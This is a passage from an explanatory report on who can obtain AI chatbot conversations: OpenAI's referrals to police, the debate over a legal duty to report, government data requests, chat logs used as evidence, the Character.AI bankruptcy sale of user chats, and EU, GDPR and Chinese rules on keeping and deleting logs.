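On 30 October, OpenAI announced in a post titled *Community safety report and new protections for teens* that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no breakdown of the referrals and no way for outsiders to check the total.

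The most obvious missing baseline is the number of referrals in earlier quarters. Without it, nobody can tell whether, or by how much, OpenAI's new criteria increased referrals after Tumbler Ridge. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, adds that the company didn't disclose which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests, or how many users or conversations they came from.

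OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so 200 referrals is about one for every 4.5 million users. This low rate doesn't show that the company referred the right people. As the earlier arithmetic showed, most people a classifier flags will be innocent when serious planners are rare. To judge the human reviewers, an outsider would need to know how many flagged accounts they examined, how many people they referred, and how many of those people turned out to be dangerous.

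OpenAI already publishes some other counts. For the first half of 2026, its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation and 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts. The company therefore made more referrals in three months than it received content requests in the previous six.

OpenAI linked to two news stories to support its claim that referrals help disrupt violent plots. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom investigators accused of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

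These dates put the start of his detention around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the third quarter began. The case doesn't prove that a murder was foiled. The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty, and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators couldn't tell whether he raised an idea himself or was responding to a suggestion from the chatbot. Including more of the log would have made the referral fairer, but would also have exposed more of his private life.

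OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. It has promised "relevant data" but hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans.

### Should the law require companies to tell the police?

Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, asked for a legal duty to report violent content after learning that OpenAI had not alerted the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that she welcomed the federal government's proposed law but criticised it for leaving out this duty.

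The best argument for a legal duty to report is that companies can now set their own thresholds for reporting, change them and keep their reasons private. Eight people had died before the public learned that OpenAI had decided not to report the shooter's account. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for reporting, but a legal duty could apply the same rule to every provider, including those that publish no threshold.

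Owen and Hayes, who study media and technology policy at McGill University, oppose centring regulation on reports to the police. They argue that a duty to report would require companies to monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that is in tension with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. They also point out that a report comes only when harm is already imminent and does not address the design choices that allowed the danger to develop.

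A legal duty to report could also produce many more mistaken reports. If the law punishes a company for missing an attacker but not for reporting an innocent user, the company has good reason to report every doubtful case. In an invented example, reviewers rank 10,000 worrying accounts, ten of which belong to people who will attack someone. If they report the top 200, they catch six of the ten. If legal pressure leads them to report the top 2,000, they catch eight, and the police receive 1,800 more names to find two more attackers. OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to work out the actual trade-off.

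Supporters of mandatory reporting can point out that US law already requires providers to report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it. But an image of abuse is itself evidence of a crime, whereas a reviewer who reads a conversation about killing someone has to judge whether it came from a future attacker, a novelist, or a frightened teenager with intrusive thoughts.

A mistaken report can be especially harmful to someone in a crisis. OpenAI said it didn't report the Tumbler Ridge account partly because it was concerned about "over-enforcement", such as the harm to a young person when police arrive unannounced. Owen and Hayes think this concern is "not entirely unreasonable", but they object to a company deciding alone whether to report.

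Some people may also stop asking for help. A teenager frightened by thoughts of hurting a classmate might tell a chatbot before telling an adult. If she expects the chatbot's maker to call the police, she may tell nobody, or use an open model where no reviewer will see what she writes. A company can't count the conversations people decide not to have, so this harm is much harder to measure than the number of referrals. Letting users choose a trusted contact might prevent some of this harm, but only for people who have someone they trust, and a person planning an attack could decline to name anyone.

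The federal government has chosen a broader approach with the Safe Social Media Act, or Bill C-34, which it introduced on 10 June 2026 (Government of Canada, 2026). The bill would impose safety requirements on social media and AI chatbots and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce them. Chatbot companies would have to act "responsibly" and have crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, told the news agency that the bill's effectiveness would depend on how the government worked out the details.

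Reporting to the police is one of those details. Sharma said that Marc Miller, the federal minister responsible for the bill, told her the government wants guidelines on when platforms should report certain content. Guidelines would be easier to revise than a statute if they led to too many mistaken reports, but companies might find them easier to ignore.

Any stricter rule would have to be compatible with the Charter. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement the government tabled in October, lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages, even without a duty to report. The protection against unreasonable search applies to intrusions by the state. If Parliament required a company to read its users' chats, a user could argue that the company was carrying out a search for the police. A company that reads them under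 its own policy is in a different position.

Owen and Hayes want a regulator to set the conditions and thresholds for reporting, and to require companies to disclose how they flag content and when they escalate it. This would address much of Sharma's complaint about OpenAI without requiring a report in every doubtful case. It could also supply the missing baseline if the regulator made companies count the people they flag, review and refer, and track what happens to them.

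Miller mentioned Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before a House of Commons committee in late 2026. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicted changes to the bill, so Parliament could still add the duty that Sharma wanted.

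## Who else can obtain the records?

OpenAI decides whether to make a referral, but it has far less choice when the police have a warrant. The same conversations can also reach an opponent in a lawsuit, an employer, a thief, or the buyer of a bankrupt provider. Of these parties, only governments have their requests regularly counted and published.

### How often governments ask

OpenAI publishes counts of the requests it receives for user data every six months. Non-content requests cover details such as a user's name, email address or payment information. Content requests cover what the user typed or uploaded and what ChatGPT answered. Emergency requests come without the usual legal papers because someone is in danger.

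| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests | Accounts whose data OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 | 8 | 0 | 60 |
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 132 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 392 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | No figure on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* |

The table skips the first half of 2025. Its last column adds up the three types of request, so it may count some accounts twice.

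Requests of all types rose 21-fold in two years, from 37 to 794, but ChatGPT also gained users quickly. Sam Altman said it had 300 million weekly users in December 2024, and OpenAI reported more than 900 million in February 2026. Based on those rough user counts, OpenAI disclosed data from 0.44 accounts per million users in both late 2024 and late 2025. For conversations alone, the rate rose from 0.06 to 0.09 per million, or about one user in 11 million.

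Growth in the number of users could explain most of the growth in disclosures until the end of 2025, but it can't explain the 2.6-fold rise in requests from late 2025 to early 2026, when the number of users grew much more slowly. In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed the conversations of 84 accounts after receiving 75 content requests. At the same ratio, the 146 content requests of early 2026 would have led to disclosures from about 160 accounts.

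In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for 62 of the 75 content requests, 146 of the 224 non-content requests and one of the ten emergency requests. It does not explain why it disclosed nothing for the rest, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it refused a request or could not find the account.

Anthropic's numbers are much smaller. It received no government requests in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received 20 non-content requests covering 55 accounts and two content requests covering eight accounts. It provided data for seven of the non-content requests and both content requests. Governments also asked it to preserve data from 29 accounts while they sought legal authority to see it.

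The largest known gap in these counts is national security requests. US law lets companies publish the number of these requests only as a range. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for late 2025, compared with 309 requests of all other kinds. Anthropic waits a year before publishing its range, which was 0 to 99 for 2024. The counts also leave out OpenAI's own referrals, demands from civil litigants, and conversations that police read on a suspect's phone.

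### Scanned, read or handed over

People who call this surveillance may mean any of three practices, which affect very different numbers of users. Software checks conversations across the whole service. Staff read a much smaller share, usually after the software has flagged something. Governments obtained conversations from 84 OpenAI accounts in six months.

That last figure is reassuring to people who fear that the police routinely read chats, but it doesn't address the objection that the scanning covers users whom nobody suspects. The company can also change what the software looks for. Engineers who have built a classifier for bomb-making could build one for political dissent, and a government could press them to.

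Scanning can also hurt people whose words no human ever reads, because the provider may close their accounts. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number of appeals. That percentage can't be used as the error rate for all the bans, because someone who opens hundreds of throwaway accounts has little reason to appeal, and some honest users will have given up.

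A user who has told a chatbot about an affair or an abortion may mind most that a stranger at the company could read it. Warrant rules don't prevent this, because the provider's staff don't need a warrant. It would help to know how many conversations staff open and how many of those turn out to be harmless, but neither company's transparency page gives these numbers.

### What the police have to show

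Investigators in the United States have three main legal tools. A subpoena is a written demand for records, which they can usually issue without a judge's approval. They need a court order for some records, and to get one they must give a judge specific facts showing that the records are relevant to an investigation. A search warrant requires probable cause, which roughly means a good reason to believe that the search will produce evidence of a crime.

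OpenAI accepts any of the three for account details, but requires a warrant or its equivalent for conversations. It notifies the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids it or a warning would be dangerous or counterproductive.

The police can also delay deletion by asking OpenAI to preserve an account's data, which it will do for up to 90 days, and for another 90 if they ask again. Suppose Mark used ChatGPT and deleted his chats on the day Ruth's money disappeared. If Ruth went to the police that week, they could ask OpenAI to save whatever it had not yet erased, and would then have up to six months to get a warrant. They would have to identify the right account, though. The address Mark wrote from might be enough if he had also used it to sign up.

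Ruth lives in Leeds, so British police would be requesting the records from an American company. OpenAI answers some foreign requests directly. For others, the police would have to use a treaty between the two governments or a newer agreement that lets British authorities send orders straight to US companies in serious cases.

Investigators can also use a warrant to find out who wrote a particular prompt. Brewster (2025), in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant*, describes federal agents who were trying to identify the administrator of a child exploitation site. While chatting with an undercover agent, the suspect mentioned using ChatGPT. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* says this led to the first known federal warrant requiring OpenAI to run a "reverse search", which uses prompts to find an unknown user.

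Like a search for Mark's wording, this requires the provider to go through the conversations of people nobody suspects. An unusual prompt may match one person, but a request for a warm reply to a widow could match thousands, including the honest engineer.

### Does the Constitution protect a chat?

OpenAI requires a warrant as a matter of company policy, but whether the law requires one is less settled. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, but in the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people generally lose this protection for information they hand to a business, such as their bank records or the phone numbers they dial. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Applied strictly, it would let the police obtain chats without a warrant, because users have given their chats to the provider.

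In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend the third-party doctrine to long records of a phone's location. Such records reveal a great deal about a person's life, and anyone who carries a phone can hardly avoid creating them. A defence lawyer could argue that a chat log reveals even more than a list of places. The lawyer could also cite a federal appeals court's 2010 ruling that the police need a warrant to read someone's email, even though the email provider holds a copy. A prosecutor could reply that it is much easier to avoid confiding in a chatbot than to avoid carrying a phone, and that users have agreed to terms that let the company's staff read their words.

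Congress added a second layer of protection in 1986 with the Stored Communications Act, which limits what the government can demand from covered services. It also forbids those services to voluntarily disclose the content of users' communications, except in emergencies and some other cases. Congress had in mind companies that carry messages between people and companies that store or process data for the public. A chatbot fits awkwardly because the user writes to software, not to another person, but the provider does store and process what the user writes.

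The judge in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits did not decide whether the Act can apply to ChatGPT. If other courts rule that it doesn't, civil litigants may gain more than the police. Courts have generally read the Act as barring litigants from subpoenaing the content of messages from a covered service. Without that protection, a divorcing husband's lawyer could subpoena his wife's chats from OpenAI, and the company would have to rely on weaker objections, such as that the request was too broad.

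### Chats as evidence

Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) reviewed public records and local news for their Washington Post article, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, and found 12 court cases from the past two years that cited chatbot logs. The true number is almost certainly higher, because police and civil litigants don't present everything they collect. ABC 17 News mentions an arson case over the Los Angeles wildfires, and a 2024 murder trial in Virginia in which a conversation with Snapchat's chatbot was key evidence.

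The police often get these chats without involving the provider. In Missouri, they suspected a student of damaging 17 cars in a campus car park, and he let them search his phone. On the night of the damage, he had asked ChatGPT, "Is there any way they could know it was me". He later pleaded guilty and received five years' probation. He could have refused the search unless the police had a warrant, but Michael Price, a lawyer at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told reporters that most people consent.

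Deleting a chat may protect a user better against a phone search than against a warrant served on the provider, which may still hold a copy.

Sam Altman has argued that conversations with AI should have the kind of legal protection that covers conversations with a doctor or lawyer, but AI conversations currently have no such general protection. Two federal courts considered narrower claims in February 2026 and reached different conclusions (Cleary Gottlieb, *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI*, 2026).

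In New York, Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned that he was under investigation for fraud and asked Claude about defence strategies. Prosecutors found the conversations on his devices. Heppner claimed attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential discussions with a lawyer out of court. Judge Rakoff rejected the claim because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to consult it. He also rejected work-product protection, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit.

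In Michigan, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti applied work-product protection to the ChatGPT conversations of a civil litigant who had no lawyer. He reasoned that if using generative AI waived this protection, the protection would disappear "in nearly every modern drafting environment" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Heppner had lawyers and consulted Claude without their direction, while the Michigan litigant was doing the work a lawyer would have done. Neither ruling does much to protect someone who asks a chatbot about leaving a marriage long before anyone expects a lawsuit.

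### Opponents in a lawsuit

Other people can obtain a person's chats without accusing them of a crime. Before a US civil trial, each side can demand relevant material from the other, a process called discovery. Waldvogel and De Vynck describe a teenager who sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, saying that their apps had damaged his mental health. Defence lawyers put his ChatGPT conversations into the public record, including one in which he asked what his father had meant by a remark about the settlement money. One of the teenager's lawyers said the logs did not affect how the case ended.

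Discovery can also expose misconduct. A tyre salesman in Michigan, whose former employer was suing him, asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted. The employer found the question after the salesman's lawyer volunteered his client's devices for a full search. The judge called the salesman's conduct "compelling evidence" that he had intentionally withheld information, and awarded the employer some of its legal fees.

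Litigants can also subpoena the provider. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil subpoenas that come through California courts, and notifies users first where it can. It may refuse to hand over an opponent's data if the litigant has not first tried to get it from the opponent. It warns that it may be unable to find an account from a name, a phone number or a network address alone. Ruth would have difficulty getting Mark's records this way, since she may know little more about him than a false name.

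A copyright lawsuit has drawn in the conversations of millions of ChatGPT users who are not parties to it. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and wanted chat logs as evidence. OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million, but the Times wanted all of them, according to The Decoder. National Law Review reports that the court ordered OpenAI to produce millions of conversations. OpenAI removes identifying details first, but removing them all is hard. Researchers who studied 1,000 leaked ChatGPT conversations found full names, addresses and ID numbers in some of them. A separate order in the same case made OpenAI keep even deleted chats until September 2025.

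### Employers and thieves

An employer can read what its staff type into a company account without a subpoena, because it manages the account, as it does with work email. The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* reports that Anthropic gives some customers' administrators tools for viewing chats and files. If an employee asks the office assistant about a pregnancy or a job offer, the employer may find out. Many workplace contracts stop the AI company from training its models on employees' messages, but they don't limit what the employer can see.

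Thieves can obtain the records by compromising either the user or the provider. A stolen session token of the kind Okta found could let a thief open the victim's account and read years of chats. Even a thief who wanted only cheap access to a model would then have material for blackmail.

Providers have also exposed chats by mistake. In March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database on the internet that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, some of which contained users' chats.

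When OpenAI was fighting the publishers' demands, it argued that keeping logs for longer, especially logs of deleted chats, would create new risks of a breach. This argument clearly served OpenAI's interests, but it is sound, and it applies equally to logs that a provider keeps for its own safety work.

### The sale of Character.AI

A provider that runs out of money can also sell its users' conversations. Character.AI let people talk to invented characters for weeks or months and stored every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In 2025, the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, 2026). It still held those users' earlier chats when it filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (Character.AI,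 *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026).

Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. The offer did not include users' chats. Character.AI put the rest of the business up for auction, including data from more than 21 million US accounts, of which minors had registered more than 2.1 million.

*Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) lists what a buyer would get. Each chat came with the user's profile and IP address (a device's address on the internet). In some chats, users had told "therapist" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The buyer would also get the risk scores Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged. These scores are safety records, but the buyer could use them for any purpose the sale terms allowed.

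The company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as its lead bidder on 14 November, one day after the firm was formed. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, but later identified it as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. On 24 November the judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder. This approval set a minimum price for the auction but did not authorize a sale.

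*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes a contract under which the buyer would pay $10 million in cash and take on some of Character.AI's liabilities. The court would have to let the chats be transferred "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" and free the buyer from liability for users' earlier interactions with the service. Character.AI's promises in the contract about consent and age checks would expire when the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy commitments for the period after that. An earlier template omitted all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set for a sale (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

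The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the deal. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that they asked the court to reject the terms or at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data. They argued that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or delete data when users asked, and could transfer the chats to a new owner without telling anyone. They also quoted the policy's promise to users: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration."

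Character.AI replied that this was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer", since the new owner would keep running the service and users would keep their characters and chat histories. The distinction has some merit, because a takeover differs from selling a list of names to advertisers, and a user who has spent a year talking to one character may well want the conversation to survive. But the buyer would still be paying for a business that includes the chats, and few users could have guessed that the promise allowed this.

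The wording of a company's privacy policy matters because US bankruptcy law gives extra protection to customer data that the company has promised not to transfer. The court may then need to appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman, who advises it on how a sale would affect customers. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) links to Bot Mutiny's own analysis, which concludes that Character.AI's policy contained no promise not to transfer customer data. The US Trustee's office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, nevertheless took the view that any sale of customer data required an ombudsman.

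Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The transfer excludes the accounts and data of users under 18, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete it around the end of the month.

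The exclusion only partly meets one of the states' main demands. The states also wanted to protect chats that adults had written as minors. A 19-year-old who told a character about self-harm at 15 now has an adult account, which would apparently go to the buyer. So would the account of a 14-year-old who lied about their age and got past the company's checks. The announcement doesn't mention whether Character.AI will delete the excluded data, and it sets no specific limit on what the buyer may do with adults' chats. It says only that the buyer is committed to high safety and privacy standards.

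If Character.AI had deleted minors' old chats soon after ending open-ended chat for them, it would have had far fewer of them to argue over. It may have had reasons to keep some chats, such as their possible use as evidence in the lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had pushed children towards suicide. But a company can keep evidence for a court without including it in a sale.

### Do people hold back?

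Fear of any of these readers, not just of a police referral, may keep people from typing something. Court files can't show how often this happens, because they contain only what people did type.

In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024), Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 users of chatbots built on large language models. Some avoided tasks that involved personal information, and some removed or falsified details before typing. Others accepted the risk because they thought the help was worth it. With 19 people and no comparison group, the study can't show how common each response is, or how much of the caution comes from fear of being recorded.

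The legal scholar Jonathon Penney measured this effect on Wikipedia, though that is a different kind of service. In June 2013, newspapers revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet data on a huge scale. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Penney compared views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the news. Views fell by between 20% and 30%. Reading about terrorism is legal, so many of the people who stopped reading these articles had presumably done nothing wrong.

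That figure may not apply to chatbots. Penney compared the same articles over time and did not assign readers at random, so other events in 2013 could explain some of the fall. The readers were also reacting to weeks of headlines about government spying, whereas a chatbot user may have seen one line about data retention when signing up. But a chat reveals much more than a page view and is usually linked to an account.

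A provider could estimate more directly how much people hold back when reminded that staff and courts may read their chats. It could give this reminder to a random half of the users who had agreed to join a study, then compare how many in each half went on to ask about their health, their marriage or the law.

After the Heppner ruling, US law firms began warning clients that prosecutors or opponents could demand their conversations with Claude and ChatGPT, according to a Reuters report quoted in beSpacific's *Major law firms are warning clients* (2026). Clients who heed the warning can ask their lawyer instead, but someone preparing a case without one, like the Michigan litigant, would have to take the risk or do without AI help.

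## What does the law require providers to keep and to delete?

Once a provider erases a conversation, no court, thief or buyer can obtain it. But some laws require providers to keep records so that people can later work out what an AI system did. Others, above all the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), require them to delete personal data they no longer need. In 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted, even where privacy laws might require the company to erase them.

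### The EU's six-month logs

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has three articles about logs, which apply only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. *Article 26* (European Commission) sets the same requirement for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work.

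When an employer uses a software company's agent to rank job applicants, the software company must keep the logs if they are stored on its servers. If the agent ranks an applicant last in March and she complains in August, the logs from the day it ranked her should still exist.

The Act is much vaguer about what a log must contain. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. For everything else, Article 12 requires only that the log help people spot risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it performs in use.

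Article 12 doesn't mention prompts or conversations, so a provider might comply by logging only times, errors and calls to outside tools. A regulator could reasonably ask for more if the danger lies in what the agent writes. The complete activity log that the Singapore Consensus recommends probably goes well beyond the legal minimum.

None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The logging articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in a list of sensitive areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October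 2026. By that month, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

### Which agents count as high-risk?

The list of sensitive areas, known as Annex III, covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that human involvement doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. AI is also high-risk under Annex I if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment.

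An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, while an agent sold for writing personal letters would not. Mark's fraud wouldn't change that, because the classification depends on the purpose the provider intends. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. The logging rules therefore don't closely track the risk of criminal misuse.

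General-purpose assistants, which include most of the agents that remember their users, are the difficult case. The draft guidelines treat a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Forbidding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's advertising promotes them. A company that sells an assistant "for any task" and shows it sorting CVs could therefore have a high-risk system, and have to keep six months of logs even on people who only ask it for recipes.

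Providers can avoid these duties by describing their products more narrowly, if the restriction is genuine. A customer who then turns a general-purpose agent into a hiring tool may take on the provider's duties. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't avoid the duties, according to Arthur Cox, because the Commission would assess linked agents as one system if their combined purpose or output materially influences a decision about someone. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft and won't be binding even when final; only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

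### Laws that assume somebody kept records

To report an incident, a company needs enough records to reconstruct it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give large developers 72 hours to report. The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, The Paypers reported in November 2026.

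Neither law specifies how long developers should keep users' conversations, and both are aimed at much larger disasters than Ruth's. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would probably fall outside that definition.

The records needed to comply with these laws are mainly about the developer's own models, like the transcripts investigators used to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. A developer with 72 hours to report would need to already have such transcripts.

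The AI Act also requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the reporting obligation starts on the same postponed dates as the other high-risk rules.

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators, a term broad enough to include AI services, to keep network logs for at least six months. These logs cover how the network runs and security events, and needn't include every conversation. Under a Chinese rule on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, a provider may supply content without a visible label if a user asks for it, but must log who received it and keep that log for at least six months.

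China's 2023 rules for generative AI services also impose duties both to delete and to keep data. Providers may not unlawfully keep prompts and usage records that could identify a user, and they must deal promptly with requests for deletion. But if they find someone using the service illegally, they must keep the relevant records and report the matter to the authorities.

### What the GDPR requires

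The GDPR, by contrast, limits the personal data a company can keep. The company needs a legal ground to hold any personal data, and it must follow three principles. Purpose limitation requires it to collect data for specified purposes and not use it later in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation limits it to the data those purposes require. Storage limitation allows it to keep data in identifiable form only for as long as the purposes last.

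Storage limitation applies whether or not a user complains, so OpenAI and Anthropic may need to justify keeping ordinary ChatGPT and Claude chats until the user deletes them. They can argue that people want their old conversations, which is a fair argument for a visible chat history. It is weaker for facts that an agent inferred and stored without being asked, particularly if the user can't see them.

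Data protection authorities have begun to apply these principles to agents. In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office warned that organisations may define an agent's purpose so broadly that it could justify almost any use of personal data. It also warned that agents may process more data than a task needs, or infer sensitive facts nobody meant them to handle. The organisation remains responsible for how its agents use personal data. In February 2026, Spain's authority published guidance that addresses memory directly. It advises organisations to separate an agent's memories by purpose and to limit how long they keep them.

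Article 17 of the GDPR adds a right to erasure. A person can ask a company to delete their data if the company no longer needs it, holds it unlawfully, or processes it only on the basis of consent that the person has withdrawn. The company normally has a month to respond. It may keep whatever data it needs to comply with a legal obligation under EU or member-state law, or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. These two exceptions matter most for agents, but there are others, such as those for freedom of expression and public health.

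### One request, three records

Suppose the honest engineer lives in Denmark, where the GDPR applies. A classifier has wrongly flagged his messages to the widow as a romance scam. He decides to leave the service and writes to ask the provider to delete everything it holds about him.

| Record | Why the provider has it | Likely answer | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent memory | To give him better help | Delete it | Very little, short of a legal claim that needs it |
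| Activity log | To run the service and keep it secure | Delete the conversations, perhaps after a short security period | A law that requires event logs, or a lawsuit |
| Safety record | To prevent misuse | Possibly keep it for a limited time | Evidence that the flag was wrong |

The memory is the easiest case because its purpose was to serve him, and he no longer wants the service. The provider has to delete the summaries and embeddings as well as the original notes. Experiments by Chen and colleagues showed that this is harder than it sounds.

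The provider may use the user's activity log for several purposes, and it has to justify each one. It no longer needs the conversations to show him his history, but it might need them briefly to investigate an attack on its systems. If the agent were high-risk, the provider would also have to keep the event log for six months once the AI Act's rules apply.

Each law makes an exception for the other. The GDPR allows a company to refuse erasure when EU law obliges it to keep the data. The AI Act's six-month period applies "unless provided otherwise" in other law, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data". The most sensible reading is that the provider must keep the events it needs to trace the system's behaviour, but can't use that duty to justify logging everything the engineer wrote. For example, the log might need to record that the agent sent an email at 09:17, but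 it usually wouldn't need the text of a love letter.

The safety record is the data the provider is most likely to refuse to delete. Preventing fraud is a legitimate interest under the GDPR, and deleting every flag on request would help people like Mark. If the engineer objects, the provider has to show compelling grounds that outweigh his interests, or that it needs the record for legal claims. He can also dispute the flag's accuracy and insist that the provider only store the data, without otherwise using it, while it checks. The GDPR calls this restriction of processing.

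That right could matter more to him than erasure. If the provider deletes the chats before it considers the flag, it destroys the evidence that he was innocent. A careful provider would have someone read the flagged conversation, correct the record, and then delete both. If a provider keeps a risk score after deleting the conversation, as Anthropic can, a European regulator could reasonably ask how it knows the score is still accurate.

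Mark could send the same request. If Ruth's bank has already complained, the provider can keep what it needs for a likely legal claim. If nobody has complained and nothing has flagged him, the provider has no particular reason to refuse, so it will lawfully erase the evidence of a fraud.

Ruth has rights too, since the notes on her garden and her widowhood are her personal data. But a provider may be unable to find the notes without knowing which account they are in, and deleting them could destroy her evidence. She would be better off asking the provider to restrict their use.

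### What the EU's top court decided about blanket retention

Europe has already had a long argument about whether companies should keep everyone's records in case the police need them. It began with telephone and internet companies. A 2006 EU directive required member states to make these companies keep traffic and location data for six months to two years. The data showed who contacted whom, when, and from where, but not what they said.

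In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck the directive down. The Court accepted that fighting serious crime was a proper aim and that such data could help, but it objected to the directive's scale and lack of limits. The directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to any crime. It set no objective limits on who could see the data and didn't require a court or independent body to approve access beforehand. The Court also pointed out that the data, taken together, could allow very precise conclusions about people's private lives.

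Several governments kept similar national laws. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court ruled that EU law doesn't allow general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data to fight crime, but does allow states to order retention targeted at particular people or places.

The Court made the rules more detailed in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). A state facing a serious threat to national security may order general retention for a limited time, subject to review. To fight serious crime, a state may also order general retention of the IP addresses from which people connect, for a limited time. The police can also have a company rapidly preserve data it already holds, sometimes called a quick freeze.

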